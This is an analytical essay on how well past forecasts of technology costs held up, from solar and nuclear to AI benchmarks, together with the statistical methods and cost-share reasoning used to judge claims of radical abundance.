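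A temporary shortage can also look like a floor on prices. In early 2021 solar prices rose because polysilicon, the main raw material for panels, had become very expensive. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher at Imperial College London, told Quartz that there might be floors that prices would "smash into on their way down". Manufacturers then built more polysilicon plants, and the shortage passed.

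### What the wind experts missed

Experts, like models, can be too pessimistic about costs. In 2015 researchers asked wind power specialists how much costs would fall, and they repeated the survey in 2020. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that the 2020 group expected costs in 2050 to be half of what the 2015 group had predicted. Costs had fallen much faster in those five years than the 2015 group expected. According to a technical brief from Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, they fell below even the experts' "low cost" estimates, which were meant to be set so that there was only a 10% chance of costs falling further.

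Extending the experience curve would not have made the forecasts much more accurate. Berkeley Lab calculates a learning rate of 35 to 46% for onshore wind over those five years, two to four times the long-term rate, and calls such a rapid fall in costs a historical anomaly.

The experts of 2020 started from the new, lower costs but still expected slow progress. They forecast a fall of 37 to 49% by 2050, which is only about 1.5 to 2% a year, less than half the long-run rate for wind turbines. They may be right this time, because offshore wind has since faced higher interest rates and more expensive materials. In 2023 the Danish developer Ørsted cancelled two large projects off New Jersey.

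### Reactors, the Space Shuttle and other expensive surprises

Forecasts of nuclear power's cost, by contrast, have been too low. In *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), the US Congressional Budget Office compared utilities' estimates with the final construction costs of 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. The average reactor cost about three times its estimate, even after adjusting for inflation.

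The utilities raised their estimates as they gained experience, but costs rose faster. For reactors begun in 1966 and 1967, they expected $612 per kilowatt and paid $1,279. For those begun in 1974 and 1975, they expected $1,263, nearly what the earlier reactors had cost, and paid $4,817. Four decades later, an early estimate for the two new reactors at Vogtle was about $14 billion, 40% of what they cost.

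The error was even larger for space launch. NASA estimated in 1972 that each Space Shuttle flight would cost about $10.5 million, or roughly $56 million in 2010 dollars. Roger Pielke and Radford Byerly calculated in 2011 that the actual average, once the Shuttle was in service, was about $1.2 billion, more than 20 times as much. NASA had planned on about 50 flights a year but never flew more than nine, so it had to spread the cost of staff and facilities over far fewer flights. The low flight rate explains only part of the error. The Shuttle averaged between four and five flights a year, and even if none of its costs had depended on the number of flights, 50 a year would have brought the average down only to about $110 million, roughly twice NASA's estimate.

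Space launch did get much cheaper later. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, estimate from 4,405 launches that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to roughly $20,000 by the early 1970s, in 2024 dollars. It then hardly changed until the early 1990s, but had fallen to $3,868 by 2025. NASA's forecast of very cheap flights was far too optimistic because it came just as costs stopped falling. When Terzi and Nicoli extended the experience curve from 2015, their cost forecasts for the following decade tended to be too high, partly because the amount sent into orbit has grown by 31% a year since 2020, compared with 4% a year in the two decades before.

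Supersonic passenger flight never recovered in that way. In 1962 the British and French governments expected to develop Concorde for £150 million to £170 million. It cost more than £1 billion, and inflation explains only part of the difference. Airlines had taken options on more than 70 aircraft, but only 14 entered service, all with the two countries' national airlines. With so few sales, the makers never gained the production experience that might have lowered costs.

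Carbon capture has been similarly disappointing. A power station in Kemper County, Mississippi, was supposed to turn coal into gas and capture most of the carbon dioxide. In 2010, the owner expected it to cost just under $3 billion. By 2017, the owner had spent about $7.5 billion, and then gave up on coal and ran the plant on natural gas. Much of the trouble was in the coal-to-gas equipment, so Kemper is better evidence about large, novel plants than about carbon capture.

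| Case | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar systems, 2020 cost per $100 of 2010 cost | $77 | $20 | 0.3 |
| US reactors begun 1966 to 1977, per kilowatt | $938 | $2,959 | 3.2 |
| Vogtle reactors, total | $14 billion | $35 billion | 2.5 |
| One Space Shuttle flight, 2010 dollars | $56 million | $1.2 billion | 21 |
| Kemper power station | $2.9 billion | $7.5 billion | 2.6 |

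The solar projections were too high by a factor of almost four, so they were at least as far off as the reactor estimates.

It is too early to know whether the hydrogen forecasts will prove too optimistic or too pessimistic. In 2021 the US Department of Energy set a goal of cutting the cost of clean hydrogen from about $5 to $1 a kilogram within ten years, a fall of 15% a year. In late 2024 the research firm BloombergNEF more than tripled its estimate of what hydrogen made with renewable electricity will cost in 2050, to between $1.60 and $5.09 a kilogram. Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues, however, cite related research on excessive pessimism about this kind of hydrogen. The $1 goal was a target, so missing it would be weak evidence about forecasters' skill, but plans that treated it as a forecast would then be badly wrong.

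### Is it the technology or the forecaster?

The cases above suggest that forecasters are too pessimistic about small, mass-produced products and too optimistic about large, complicated projects, but the difference may instead be due to who made the forecasts. The solar projections came from academics and official agencies, while the estimates for reactors, the Shuttle and Concorde came from organizations that wanted permission or money to build them. A utility that gives a low estimate is more likely to get its reactor approved.

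In *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?*, Gambhir, Green and colleagues (2021) tested three forecasting methods on both offshore wind and nuclear power: extending past learning rates, surveying experts, and estimating the cost of each component with expert help. Since 2014, offshore wind costs have fallen faster than any of the methods predicted, while reactor construction costs have risen faster than any predicted. None of these forecasts was made to sell a technology, so self-interest can't fully explain the errors.

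The comparison is imperfect because it mixes British, American and worldwide figures, and because experts surveyed on nuclear power were asked to assume favourable regulation, which probably made their estimates too low. Offshore wind is also hard to fit to any simple rule, because the turbines are enormous and difficult to install at sea. Gambhir and colleagues give much of the credit to steady government support, including guaranteed prices. In 2011 the think tank Policy Exchange argued that Britain was building too quickly for companies to learn from the programme, a criticism that looked misguided ten years later.

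Trancik, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Informed investments in clean energy technologies*, also report that forecasters have underestimated how fast renewables would improve and spread, and overestimated nuclear power and bioenergy with carbon capture. They discuss the possibility that experts are too pessimistic about their own technology, because they know the obstacles well and people are bad at imagining how small improvements add up. Experts may also fear embarrassment. Gambhir told Quartz that they "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs in ten years, which is almost exactly how much the cost of solar systems fell in the 2010s.

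### Experts against simple formulas

If experts and complicated models both make large errors, a simple formula might do better. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tests this on six energy technologies. It compares actual costs in 2019 with the ranges experts had given in earlier surveys, and with forecasts the researchers generated from the same starting years using four statistical methods based on either Wright's law or Moore's law.

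The true cost should fall within a forecaster's 5th-to-95th percentile range about nine times in ten. The formulas' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, reports that the formulas' middle estimates were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

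But both approaches underestimated progress. For five of the six technologies, their middle estimates for 2019 were higher than the actual cost. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because energy policy and markets changed in ways that past data did not reflect. The formulas could not account for a wave of subsidies, and apparently most of the experts did not expect it either.

The result is encouraging for simple formulas, but the test was small. It covered at most ten years, and the same policies affected several of the technologies, so it provides fewer than six independent cases. The researchers warn against concluding that formulas are better in general. New technologies may have no data to put into a formula, which leaves experts as the only source.

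The study also includes 2030 cost forecasts for ten technologies. The experts' ranges are generally narrower than the formulas', which suggests that the experts are still overconfident. The formulas predict lower costs than the experts do for modular technologies, which manufacturers can make in many identical units, and higher costs for less modular ones. If the past pattern continues, the formulas will be more accurate than the experts for both kinds.

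Considering policy, economics and social factors can make experts less confident. In an experiment described by Gambhir and colleagues, Savage and colleagues (2021) asked 133 people about electric and self-driving vehicles and told one group to think explicitly about these factors. That group gave wider ranges for the future and was less overconfident about facts that the researchers could already check, such as present-day values. Wider ranges are an improvement if people tend to be overconfident, but the experiment could not show whether the forecasts were more accurate, because the forecast dates had not yet arrived.

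Another approach is to ask experts only about what they know well, such as a technology's complexity and need for customization. Sievert, Schmidt and Steffen did this for direct air capture. According to Mueller and colleagues, the three also tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power (which uses mirrors to collect heat), and the predicted ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. However, everyone involved already knew how those costs had turned out.

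### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

Few people have checked broad technology forecasts as carefully as forecasts of energy costs. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked a panel to judge the list, and the panel decided that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time. The share was about 80% in computing and communications and below 50% in every other field.

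Albright noticed that the successful fields had long, steady trends of falling cost and rising performance, which made them easier to predict and made optimistic forecasts more likely to be right.

MIT's magazine *Technology Review* did worse with its lists of coming breakthroughs. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined 40 breakthroughs from these lists and found that only four had reached $10 billion in sales. That threshold is a much harder test than Albright's, because an invention can work well and still sell less. The ten to fifteen years allowed may also have been too short for some inventions.

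In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) found that the evidence on forecasts looking ten years or more ahead supports few conclusions. Most old forecasts are too vague to score, and hardly any include a probability. Forecasters also score better if they predict easy things, and researchers rarely measure difficulty. So Albright's 80% and the magazine's 10% are not reliable estimates of the success rate of technology forecasts in general. The contrast within Kahn and Wiener's list is more informative, because the same two people made all the predictions at the same time and the same panel judged them.

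### Most people expected too little from AI

Sceptics have recently done badly at forecasting AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to eighteen months.

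| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working hours | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
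| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (survey of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on both tests, but his forecasts were still much too low. He says he assumed that AI, which had started improving faster in 2024, would partly return to its earlier pace. He also says he tended to expect a test score to rise from 10% to 12% in the time it takes to rise from 2% to 4%. On a steady trend, it would rise to about 20%, because scores double in equal periods.

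Solar cost forecasters made similar mistakes when they expected a rapid, steady trend to slow soon. Such mistakes are good evidence against dismissing a forecast just because it sounds extreme. They are weaker evidence about how often extreme forecasts come true, because all the questions in the table depend on the recent speed of AI progress. If progress had slowed in 2025, most of these forecasts would have been too high.

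Measured accuracy also depends on which forecasts are chosen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small tally of the most publicized predictions, counts only one of five settled predictions as correct. The misses include Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five hand-picked predictions are weak evidence, but the two tallies could both be right, because famous people make headlines by predicting things on short deadlines, while panels of forecasters give cautious middle estimates.

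### Does success with AI carry over to physical goods?

The leaders of AI companies, some of whom predict abundance, have been more accurate about AI than most of their critics, so their predictions about AI itself deserve weight. If they say that AI will soon design better reactors, it would be unwise to dismiss them just because AI has never done so before. But the abundance forecasts also require someone to build the reactors cheaply.

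Revenue shows that customers value AI, but not whether AI has made goods such as bread or steel cheaper. A company's revenue is its price multiplied by the quantity it sells, so $100 billion could come from a few expensive services or a vast number of cheap ones. Most forecasters underestimated what AI could do, but they were about right to expect no large effects on output or employment by now. Todd, who shared that expectation, says there have been none.

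Success on one kind of forecasting question often doesn't carry over to another. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to find out how much this success declines on unusual ones. The cost of electricity in 2039 is an unusual question in at least one way, because forecasters must wait thirteen years for the answer and can't practise on hundreds of similar cases. Kahn and Wiener's list is more direct evidence of the problem, since they were mostly right about computers but mostly wrong about other things.

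Musk's record on physical products is mixed. Terzi and Nicoli find that launch costs began falling faster around 2010, when his company SpaceX introduced the Falcon 9 rocket, so he has helped make space launches much cheaper. But Tesla announced a starting price of $39,900 when it unveiled the Cybertruck in 2019. When deliveries began four years later, the cheapest version on its price list was $60,990, over a quarter more than the announced price after adjusting for inflation.

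Todd's rule of thumb that company leaders' deadlines can slip by a factor of three may not be enough to correct the abundance forecasts, because it comes from predictions about software over a year or two and adjusts only the date. Under that rule, Musk's ten years might become thirty, which would move the end of money from 2036 to about 2056. But forecasts can also be wrong about cost. The utilities that built reactors in the 1970s were wrong about both cost and time, and another twenty years would not have made their reactors any cheaper.

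## How can the cost record be turned into a probability?

A single predicted cost for 2039 isn't very useful without some idea of how wrong it could be. Farmer and Lafond worked out how large the errors should be for the simplest kind of forecast, one that extends a past trend. Their method needs only a technology's yearly costs and gives a range of future costs with probabilities.

### A trend with lasting surprises

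The method starts with the logarithm of each year's cost, because equal percentage changes then become equal steps. It assumes that

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + surprise

The drift is the average yearly change. The surprise is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero. Its standard deviation, or typical size, is the volatility, K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift.

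In this random walk model, an unexpected change in cost carries over into later forecasts. If a shortage makes solar panels 15% more expensive than the trend, next year's forecast starts from the higher price. The older approach fits a straight line through the log costs and forecasts that costs will return to it. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecasts better on average, especially a few years ahead.

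A forecaster with m yearly changes estimates the drift as their average, which is the last log cost minus the first, divided by m. The scatter of the changes around that average gives the volatility. The forecast for T years ahead is the latest log cost plus T times the drift, and its error has a variance (the square of its standard deviation) of

K² × (T + T²/m)

The T inside the brackets accounts for future surprises, since each year adds one more. The T²/m accounts for error in the forecaster's estimate of the drift. An average of m noisy changes typically misses the true drift by K/√m, and over T years that error grows T times larger. When a forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back, half of the variance comes from error in the estimated drift.

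In practice surprises tend to come in runs, a pattern called autocorrelation, so one year above the trend often follows another. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by letting each surprise include a fraction, θ, of the previous year's shock. For long forecasts from long records, this multiplies the variance by roughly (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). At their preferred value of 0.63 the factor is 1.9, which makes the range of likely log costs almost 40% wider.

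### Six thousand forecasts of the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts, which are forecasts of past years made using only earlier data. They took six years of costs at a time, forecast every later year for which they had data, up to 20 years ahead, and repeated this for every possible starting year. This produced 6,391 forecasts across 53 technologies. They then divided each error by the technology's volatility so that they could compare errors for technologies as different as milk and transistors.

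The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but without the correction for runs, the formula predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones. With θ at 0.63, the predictions matched well at almost every horizon. Farmer and Lafond also simulated thousands of datasets to see how much mismatch chance alone would produce, and the mismatch in the real data was within that range.

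This is a good result, but Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it made the errors match. When they estimated θ from each technology's own data, the average was about 0.25, and their simulations rejected that value. The higher value may compensate for another fault in the model, such as drifts that change over time. They admit they can't tell whether the model is correctly specified.

The 6,391 forecasts are also less evidence than they seem, because long records produce far more forecasts than short ones. Going by the lengths of the series, 1,270 of the forecasts, a fifth of the total, are about American milk. The six longest series (milk, magnesium, aluminium, transistors, computer memory and solar modules) supply more than half. Only nine series are long enough to test a forecast 20 years ahead. But Farmer and Lafond found that the results look much the same when they give every technology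 equal weight, or when they drop half the technologies at random.

At horizons beyond 11 years, costs tended to fall slightly less than the method forecast. The data are sparser at those horizons, so the bias may not be real. If it is, abundance by the late 2030s is a little less likely than the formula implies.

### Does counting production help?

Lafond and colleagues built a version based on Wright's law, in which the change in log cost is the experience exponent, b, times the change in log cumulative production, plus a surprise. When they tested it on 51 of the same technologies, it was only slightly more accurate than extending the trend over time. It should have done much better, because the hindcasts used actual later production, which a real forecaster could not have known.

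Cumulative production grows too smoothly to add much information. Suppose yearly output grows by 10% on average, with typical swings of 10 percentage points. A formula from Lafond and colleagues implies that growth in cumulative production then swings by only about 2 points, so cumulative production is little more than a measure of elapsed time. For solar modules, including production reduces the volatility from 0.153 to 0.145.

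Way and colleagues used the production version to forecast the costs of solar power, wind power and batteries from various past years, and most of the later costs fell within the 95% ranges. If the world quickly replaces fossil fuels, their range for solar electricity in 2050 is roughly $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour. The wide range reflects real uncertainty, but it includes both radical abundance and a fairly ordinary price.

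### The solar forecast of 2013

Farmer and Lafond also forecast solar module prices, and we can now check that forecast. It starts from $0.82 a watt in 2013, with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. For 2025, their formula gives a median of about $0.25 a watt and a 95% range from $0.05 to $1.23, in 2013 dollars. They also estimated a chance of about 5% that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

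The global price was close to the forecast in 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer use a figure of about $0.23 in 2013 dollars for that year, compared with a median forecast of $0.30. More recent prices vary by market. pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026) gives the price of Chinese exports of a common module type, and InfoLink's *pv spot price 20251105* (2025) gives the price inside China. PV Tech's *European PV module prices stabilise ‘at the bottom’ in October* gives European prices. For the United States, PV Tech's *US solar module prices stabilise at US$0.28/W in November* gives a lower figure than S&P Global's average of 33 cents in December 2025. The last column of the table adjusts for inflation of about 37% since 2013.

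| Market | Price per watt | In 2013 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese exports, January 2026 | $0.115 | $0.08 |
| Inside China, November 2025 | RMB 0.64 to 0.70 | $0.07 |
| Europe, October 2025 | €0.094 to €0.099 | $0.08 |
| United States, late 2025 | $0.28 to $0.33 | $0.20 to $0.24 |
| Median forecast for 2025 | | $0.25 |

American buyers, whose prices include tariffs, pay almost exactly the median price the formula gave twelve years earlier. Buyers in Europe and China pay about a third of that. All these prices are within the 95% range. Chinese export prices were even lower in mid-December 2025, at roughly $0.06 in 2013 dollars. Without the correction for runs of surprises, the bottom of the range would have been $0.075, and the export price would have fallen below it.

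Some of the recent fall in prices may not reflect lower costs. PV Tech reported in August 2026 that weak demand had pushed the price of Chinese wafers, the thin slices of silicon in solar cells, below the cost of making them. According to PV Tech's *PV Price Watch*, Chinese policies, including minimum prices, had already helped raise the price of polysilicon by 39% in the first eleven months of 2025. Prices below cost can't last, so the real fall in costs is probably somewhat closer to the median forecast than the export price suggests.

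The forecast did well, but the top of its range was about 25 times the bottom, so the outcome was likely to fall within it. The thousands of hindcasts are better evidence for the method.

### A worked example

A hypothetical technology has a drift of −0.10, a volatility of 0.15 and a record of 30 yearly changes, numbers close to those for solar modules. How likely is its cost to fall tenfold in ten years?

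The forecast change in log cost is 10 × −0.10 = −1.00. Since e^(−1.00) is 0.37, the median forecast is 37% of today's cost. The variance of the error is 0.15² × (10 + 100/30) = 0.0225 × 13.3 = 0.30, so the standard deviation is 0.55. A tenfold fall is a change of −2.30 in log cost, which is 1.30 below the forecast, or 2.4 standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability of a fall at least that large is about 0.9%.

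With θ at 0.63, the full correction multiplies the variance by 1.8 in this case. The standard deviation rises to 0.74, so a tenfold fall is 1.8 standard deviations away and has a probability of about 4%. Lafond and colleagues prefer a smaller correction, 0.19, which gives 2%. For a technology with the same volatility but no drift, the full correction raises the probability from about 0.001% to 0.09%.

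| Drift | θ | Median cost in ten years | 90% range | Chance of a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0 | 37% of today's | 15% to 91% | 0.9% |
| −0.10 | 0.19 | 37% | 13% to 104% | 2% |
| −0.10 | 0.63 | 37% | 11% to 123% | 4% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 41% to 246% | 0.001% |
| 0 | 0.63 | 100% | 30% to 335% | 0.09% |

The correction makes a tenfold fall in cost four times as likely, but it does not make the forecast more optimistic. The median stays the same, and the chance that the cost will be higher in ten years than it is now also rises, from 3% to 9%. The 4% probability of a tenfold fall mostly reflects how little we know about the next ten years.

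A volatility of 0.15 is also high for a technology that improves at this rate. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies tend to be more volatile, and their fitted line gives a volatility of about 0.10 for a drift of −0.10. At that volatility, the chance of a tenfold fall is about 0.3%, even with the larger correction. For a technology with no drift, the line gives only 0.02, which makes a tenfold fall practically impossible.

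Fuel prices are much more volatile than that, but over long periods they tend to return to an average, while a random walk can drift ever further from its starting point. Way and colleagues therefore use a mean-reverting model for coal, oil and gas instead. Their 95% range for oil in 2050 is $20 to $110 a barrel. If oil costs $60 today, a tenfold fall would bring it to $6, far below that range.

### Where the method can go wrong

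Short records make extreme outcomes look likely. If the technology in the example had only five yearly changes on record instead of 30, the T²/m in the formula would rise from 3.3 to 20. The chance of a tenfold fall would rise from 4% to about 14%, after also allowing for uncertainty about the volatility, and the chance of a higher cost to about 20%. The 14% comes from a lack of evidence, though a developer with five good years of data could quote it as a sign of promise. For PEM electrolysers, a real example, Way and colleagues estimate that costs fall by about 9% a year, but the data are so few and erratic that the true rate could plausibly be anything from zero to 18%.

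Technologies that fail early don't appear in the data. Farmer and Lafond needed a series of yearly costs, so a product had to stay on sale for years to enter the sample. They also left the 13 technologies without significant improvement out of the hindcasts, so the hindcasts show only how well the method works for a technology that has already begun to get cheaper. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) cautions that a learning curve applies only to technologies already on the market, and that costs may even rise before a technology gets there. The formula therefore can't be applied directly to fusion, which has no cost record.

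Trends can also break. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) argues that any mathematical description of a technology's cost will probably fail when the technology itself changes substantially. A trend fitted to the price of aluminium before 1886 could not have predicted the collapse that followed the invention of electrolytic smelting. Breaks can also raise costs, as when the cost of building American coal power stations began to rise around 1980 after falling for decades. Farmer and Lafond reply that their data include several breaks, so the hindcast errors already reflect them. That is a fair answer for breaks as large and as frequent as those in the sample, but not for larger ones.

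Another problem with the production version of the method is that it requires a forecast of future production. If cumulative production of solar modules keeps growing by 37% a year for ten years, the exponent that Lafond and colleagues estimate implies that the cost will fall to about 30% of its starting level, with roughly a 3% chance of a tenfold fall. If production grows at half that rate, the cost will fall only to 55%, and the chance of a tenfold fall is about 0.1%. The error formula treats future production as known, so it leaves out this uncertainty.

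Using the time trend instead only hides the difficulty, because the record contains few cases that show what happens to a cost trend when production growth slows. Solar power's production growth, for example, must slow within about ten years.

### Which technologies count as comparable?

The choice of reference class changes the answer more than any of these problems. The table below gives the average probability for each class, calculated by applying the formula, with θ at 0.63, to each of the 66 technologies that Farmer and Lafond list. Each technology's probability is for the ten years after its data end, so the averages are base rates and not forecasts from 2026.

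| Reference class | Number of technologies | Average chance of a tenfold fall in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All technologies | 66 | 7% |
| Only those with significant improvement | 53 | 9% |
| Energy | 10 | 1% |
| Information (chips, memory, disks, laser diodes, DNA sequencing) | 5 | 91% |
| Everything except information | 61 | Under 1% |

The 7% figure for all technologies is misleading because nearly all of it comes from the five information technologies, so it depends mainly on how many of those the researchers happened to include. With data on ten more chemicals and no more electronics, it would have been about 6%.

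A broader class of goods gives a lower figure. In the supplement to their study, Way and colleagues show the average yearly price changes of a wide range of American manufactured goods from 1958 to 2011. Most are close to zero, and the fastest fall, in computer electronics, is about 16% a year. At that rate a tenfold fall takes 13 years, so none of these goods fell in price fast enough on average to become ten times cheaper in a decade. But these are broad categories, and one product in a category can improve much faster than the rest.

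The reference class matters less for a technology with a long cost record, because that record already provides the drift and volatility. It matters most for new technologies. A forecaster who applies the cost record of American nuclear power to fusion gets a probability of about 0.1% for a tenfold fall in ten years, while one who applies the record of solar modules gets about 4%. Someone who thinks AI-designed reactors have a 10% chance of behaving like computer chips, and will otherwise behave like ordinary energy technologies, gets a 10% probability of the same fall. Nearly all of that probability comes from the 10% chance, which is the forecaster's own judgment.

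So arguments about radical abundance are largely about which class a product belongs in. It is best to choose the class before calculating anything, based on how the product gets cheaper. A forecaster who puts reactors or houses in the same class as chips should be able to name something in them that could keep shrinking as the parts of a chip did.

Solar electricity has a long enough record to test Altman's forecast of "wildly abundant" energy, read here as a tenfold fall in cost by the end of 2039. Way and colleagues estimate a drift of −0.124 and a volatility of 0.109 for the whole cost of solar electricity, not just the modules. These values give a median forecast of 20% of today's cost after 13 years, and about a 12% chance of a tenfold fall. With the slower decline that Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast, about 8.5% a year, the chance is 2 or 3%. Both estimates leave out storage and assume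 that AI does not change the drift.

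## How much cheaper does a product get when one input becomes nearly free?

If solar electricity became ten times cheaper, household electricity bills would fall by much less, because they also cover wires, storage and staff. The same limit applies to every forecast that cheap energy or cheap thinking will make other things cheap. How far a product's price falls depends on the input's cost share, which is the fraction of the product's total cost that goes to that input, and on how easily producers can replace other inputs with the cheap one.

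### The cost-share rule

Suppose a product costs $1 to make and a fraction s of that goes to one input, so that everything else costs 1 − s. The input then becomes f times cheaper, and the producer keeps using the same amount of everything. The input now costs s/f, and the total is

new cost = 1 − s + s/f

If an input makes up 25% of the cost of a $1 product, making that input ten times cheaper lowers the product's cost to 77.5 cents, and making it free lowers the cost only to 75 cents.

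| Input's share of cost | Input ten times cheaper | Hundred times cheaper | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.5% of the old cost | 95% | 95% |
| 25% | 77.5% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 19% | 11% | 10% |
| 95% | 14.5% | 6% | 5% |

Under this rule, a nearly free input can make a product ten times cheaper only if it originally made up at least 90% of the product's cost. Even for aluminium, electricity was only 28% of the price in the earlier example.

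The share should include the input's use at earlier stages of production. Assembly-line wages are a small part of the price of a car, but the prices of its steel, tyres and electronics also include wages. When wages at every stage are counted, labour's share of the cost of most products is much larger than its share in a factory's own accounts.

### When producers can switch inputs

Producers usually change how much of each input they use when prices change. An engineer with unlimited cheap design time can find a shape for a beam that needs less steel, so design work can replace some of the steel, but not all of it.

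Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one input becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, and producers respond by using about 5% more of it relative to the other, the elasticity is 0.5. An elasticity of zero means fixed proportions. When the elasticity is the same at all prices, the cost-share rule becomes

new cost = [(1 − s) + s × f^(σ − 1)]^(1/(1 − σ))

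This formula is undefined when the elasticity is exactly 1, and the new cost is then f^(−s). The table applies both formulas to an input that initially makes up half of the total cost.

| Elasticity | Input ten times cheaper | Hundred times cheaper | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% of the old cost | 50.5% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 30% | 25% |
| 1 | 32% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 18% | 2% | 0% |

If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the product's cost has a floor however cheap the input becomes, because the producer always needs some of the other inputs, and these come to make up most of the cost. If the elasticity is 1 or higher, there is no floor. A forecaster who expects cheap AI to make everything cheap is therefore assuming either that AI accounts for a very large share of costs or that the elasticity is high. Elasticities are hard to know in advance because economists estimate them from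 ordinary price changes, not hundredfold ones.

### What free solar panels would save a household

A hypothetical household uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month and pays $150, both close to American averages. To give solar power the most favorable case, the example assumes that all the electricity comes from solar farms like the earlier one, which cost $1 million each and supply power at $48 per megawatt-hour. Half of the electricity passes through batteries, which cost $65 per megawatt-hour stored. The other amounts in the table are assumed round numbers.

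| Part of the monthly bill | Today | Free panels | Free solar electricity | Free storage too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar electricity | $43 | $33 | $0 | $0 |
| Storage | $29 | $29 | $29 | $0 |
| Transmission (long-distance lines) | $18 | $18 | $18 | $18 |
| Distribution (local lines) | $45 | $45 | $45 | $45 |
| Billing, taxes and other charges | $15 | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| Total | $150 | $140 | $107 | $78 |

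Free panels would save only $10 because they make up 28% of the cost of building a one-megawatt solar farm, at the American price of about 28 cents a watt. Even if the electricity and the batteries were both free, the bill would fall by just under half. Radical abundance would require a bill of $15, which is less than the cost of transmission alone in this example.

A household could avoid paying for the wires by installing panels and batteries at home and leaving the grid. This substitution would become more attractive as equipment got cheaper. But a rooftop system in the United States costs around $3 a watt, mostly for installation, sales and permits, so free panels would lower its price by only about a tenth. The household would also need enough storage for dark winter weeks, which the $29 in the table does not include.

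### Can thinking become as cheap as electricity?

The cost of a data centre shows how far the cost of intelligence still is from the cost of electricity. Altman expects the first to converge to the second eventually.

The research group Epoch AI models a typical American AI data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment. Owning and running it costs about $8.5 billion a year, once the purchase of chips and buildings has been spread over their lifetimes. The equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average, cooling and other overheads add 14% to its electricity use, and power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The yearly electricity use is therefore

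1 gigawatt × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours = 7.1 million megawatt-hours

which costs about $590 million, or 7% of the total. Put another way, for every megawatt-hour the data centre uses, its owner spends $83 on electricity and more than $1,100 on everything else.

Other estimates give electricity a somewhat larger share. Mujtaba reports in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* that the chairman of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn expects a yearly electricity bill of $1.3 billion and hardware depreciation six times as large, which makes electricity 14% of the two together. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the research firm Bernstein also estimates $1.3 billion for electricity, but at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly twice the price Epoch AI uses, and apparently with the site drawing full power all year. John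 Q (2026) uses a much higher share in *AI Electricity use*, 25% of what OpenAI spends on serving its customers, but only as an assumption for a rough calculation.

How far other costs must fall depends on how close the total must come to the cost of electricity. If the total may be twice the cost of electricity, the other costs in Epoch AI's model must fall from $7.9 billion to $590 million a year, a factor of 13. If the total may be only 10% above the cost of electricity, they must fall by a factor of about 134. On Foxconn's figures, hardware costs would have to fall by a factor of six to meet the twice-electricity standard.

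Lower profits could account for some of the savings. Bernstein estimates that gross profit at Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, accounts for about 29% of spending on AI data centres. Without that profit, construction would cost $25 billion per gigawatt instead of Bernstein's $35 billion. Longer-lasting chips would also reduce costs. In Epoch AI's model, the yearly cost is about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Even at seven years, electricity is only 8% of the total.

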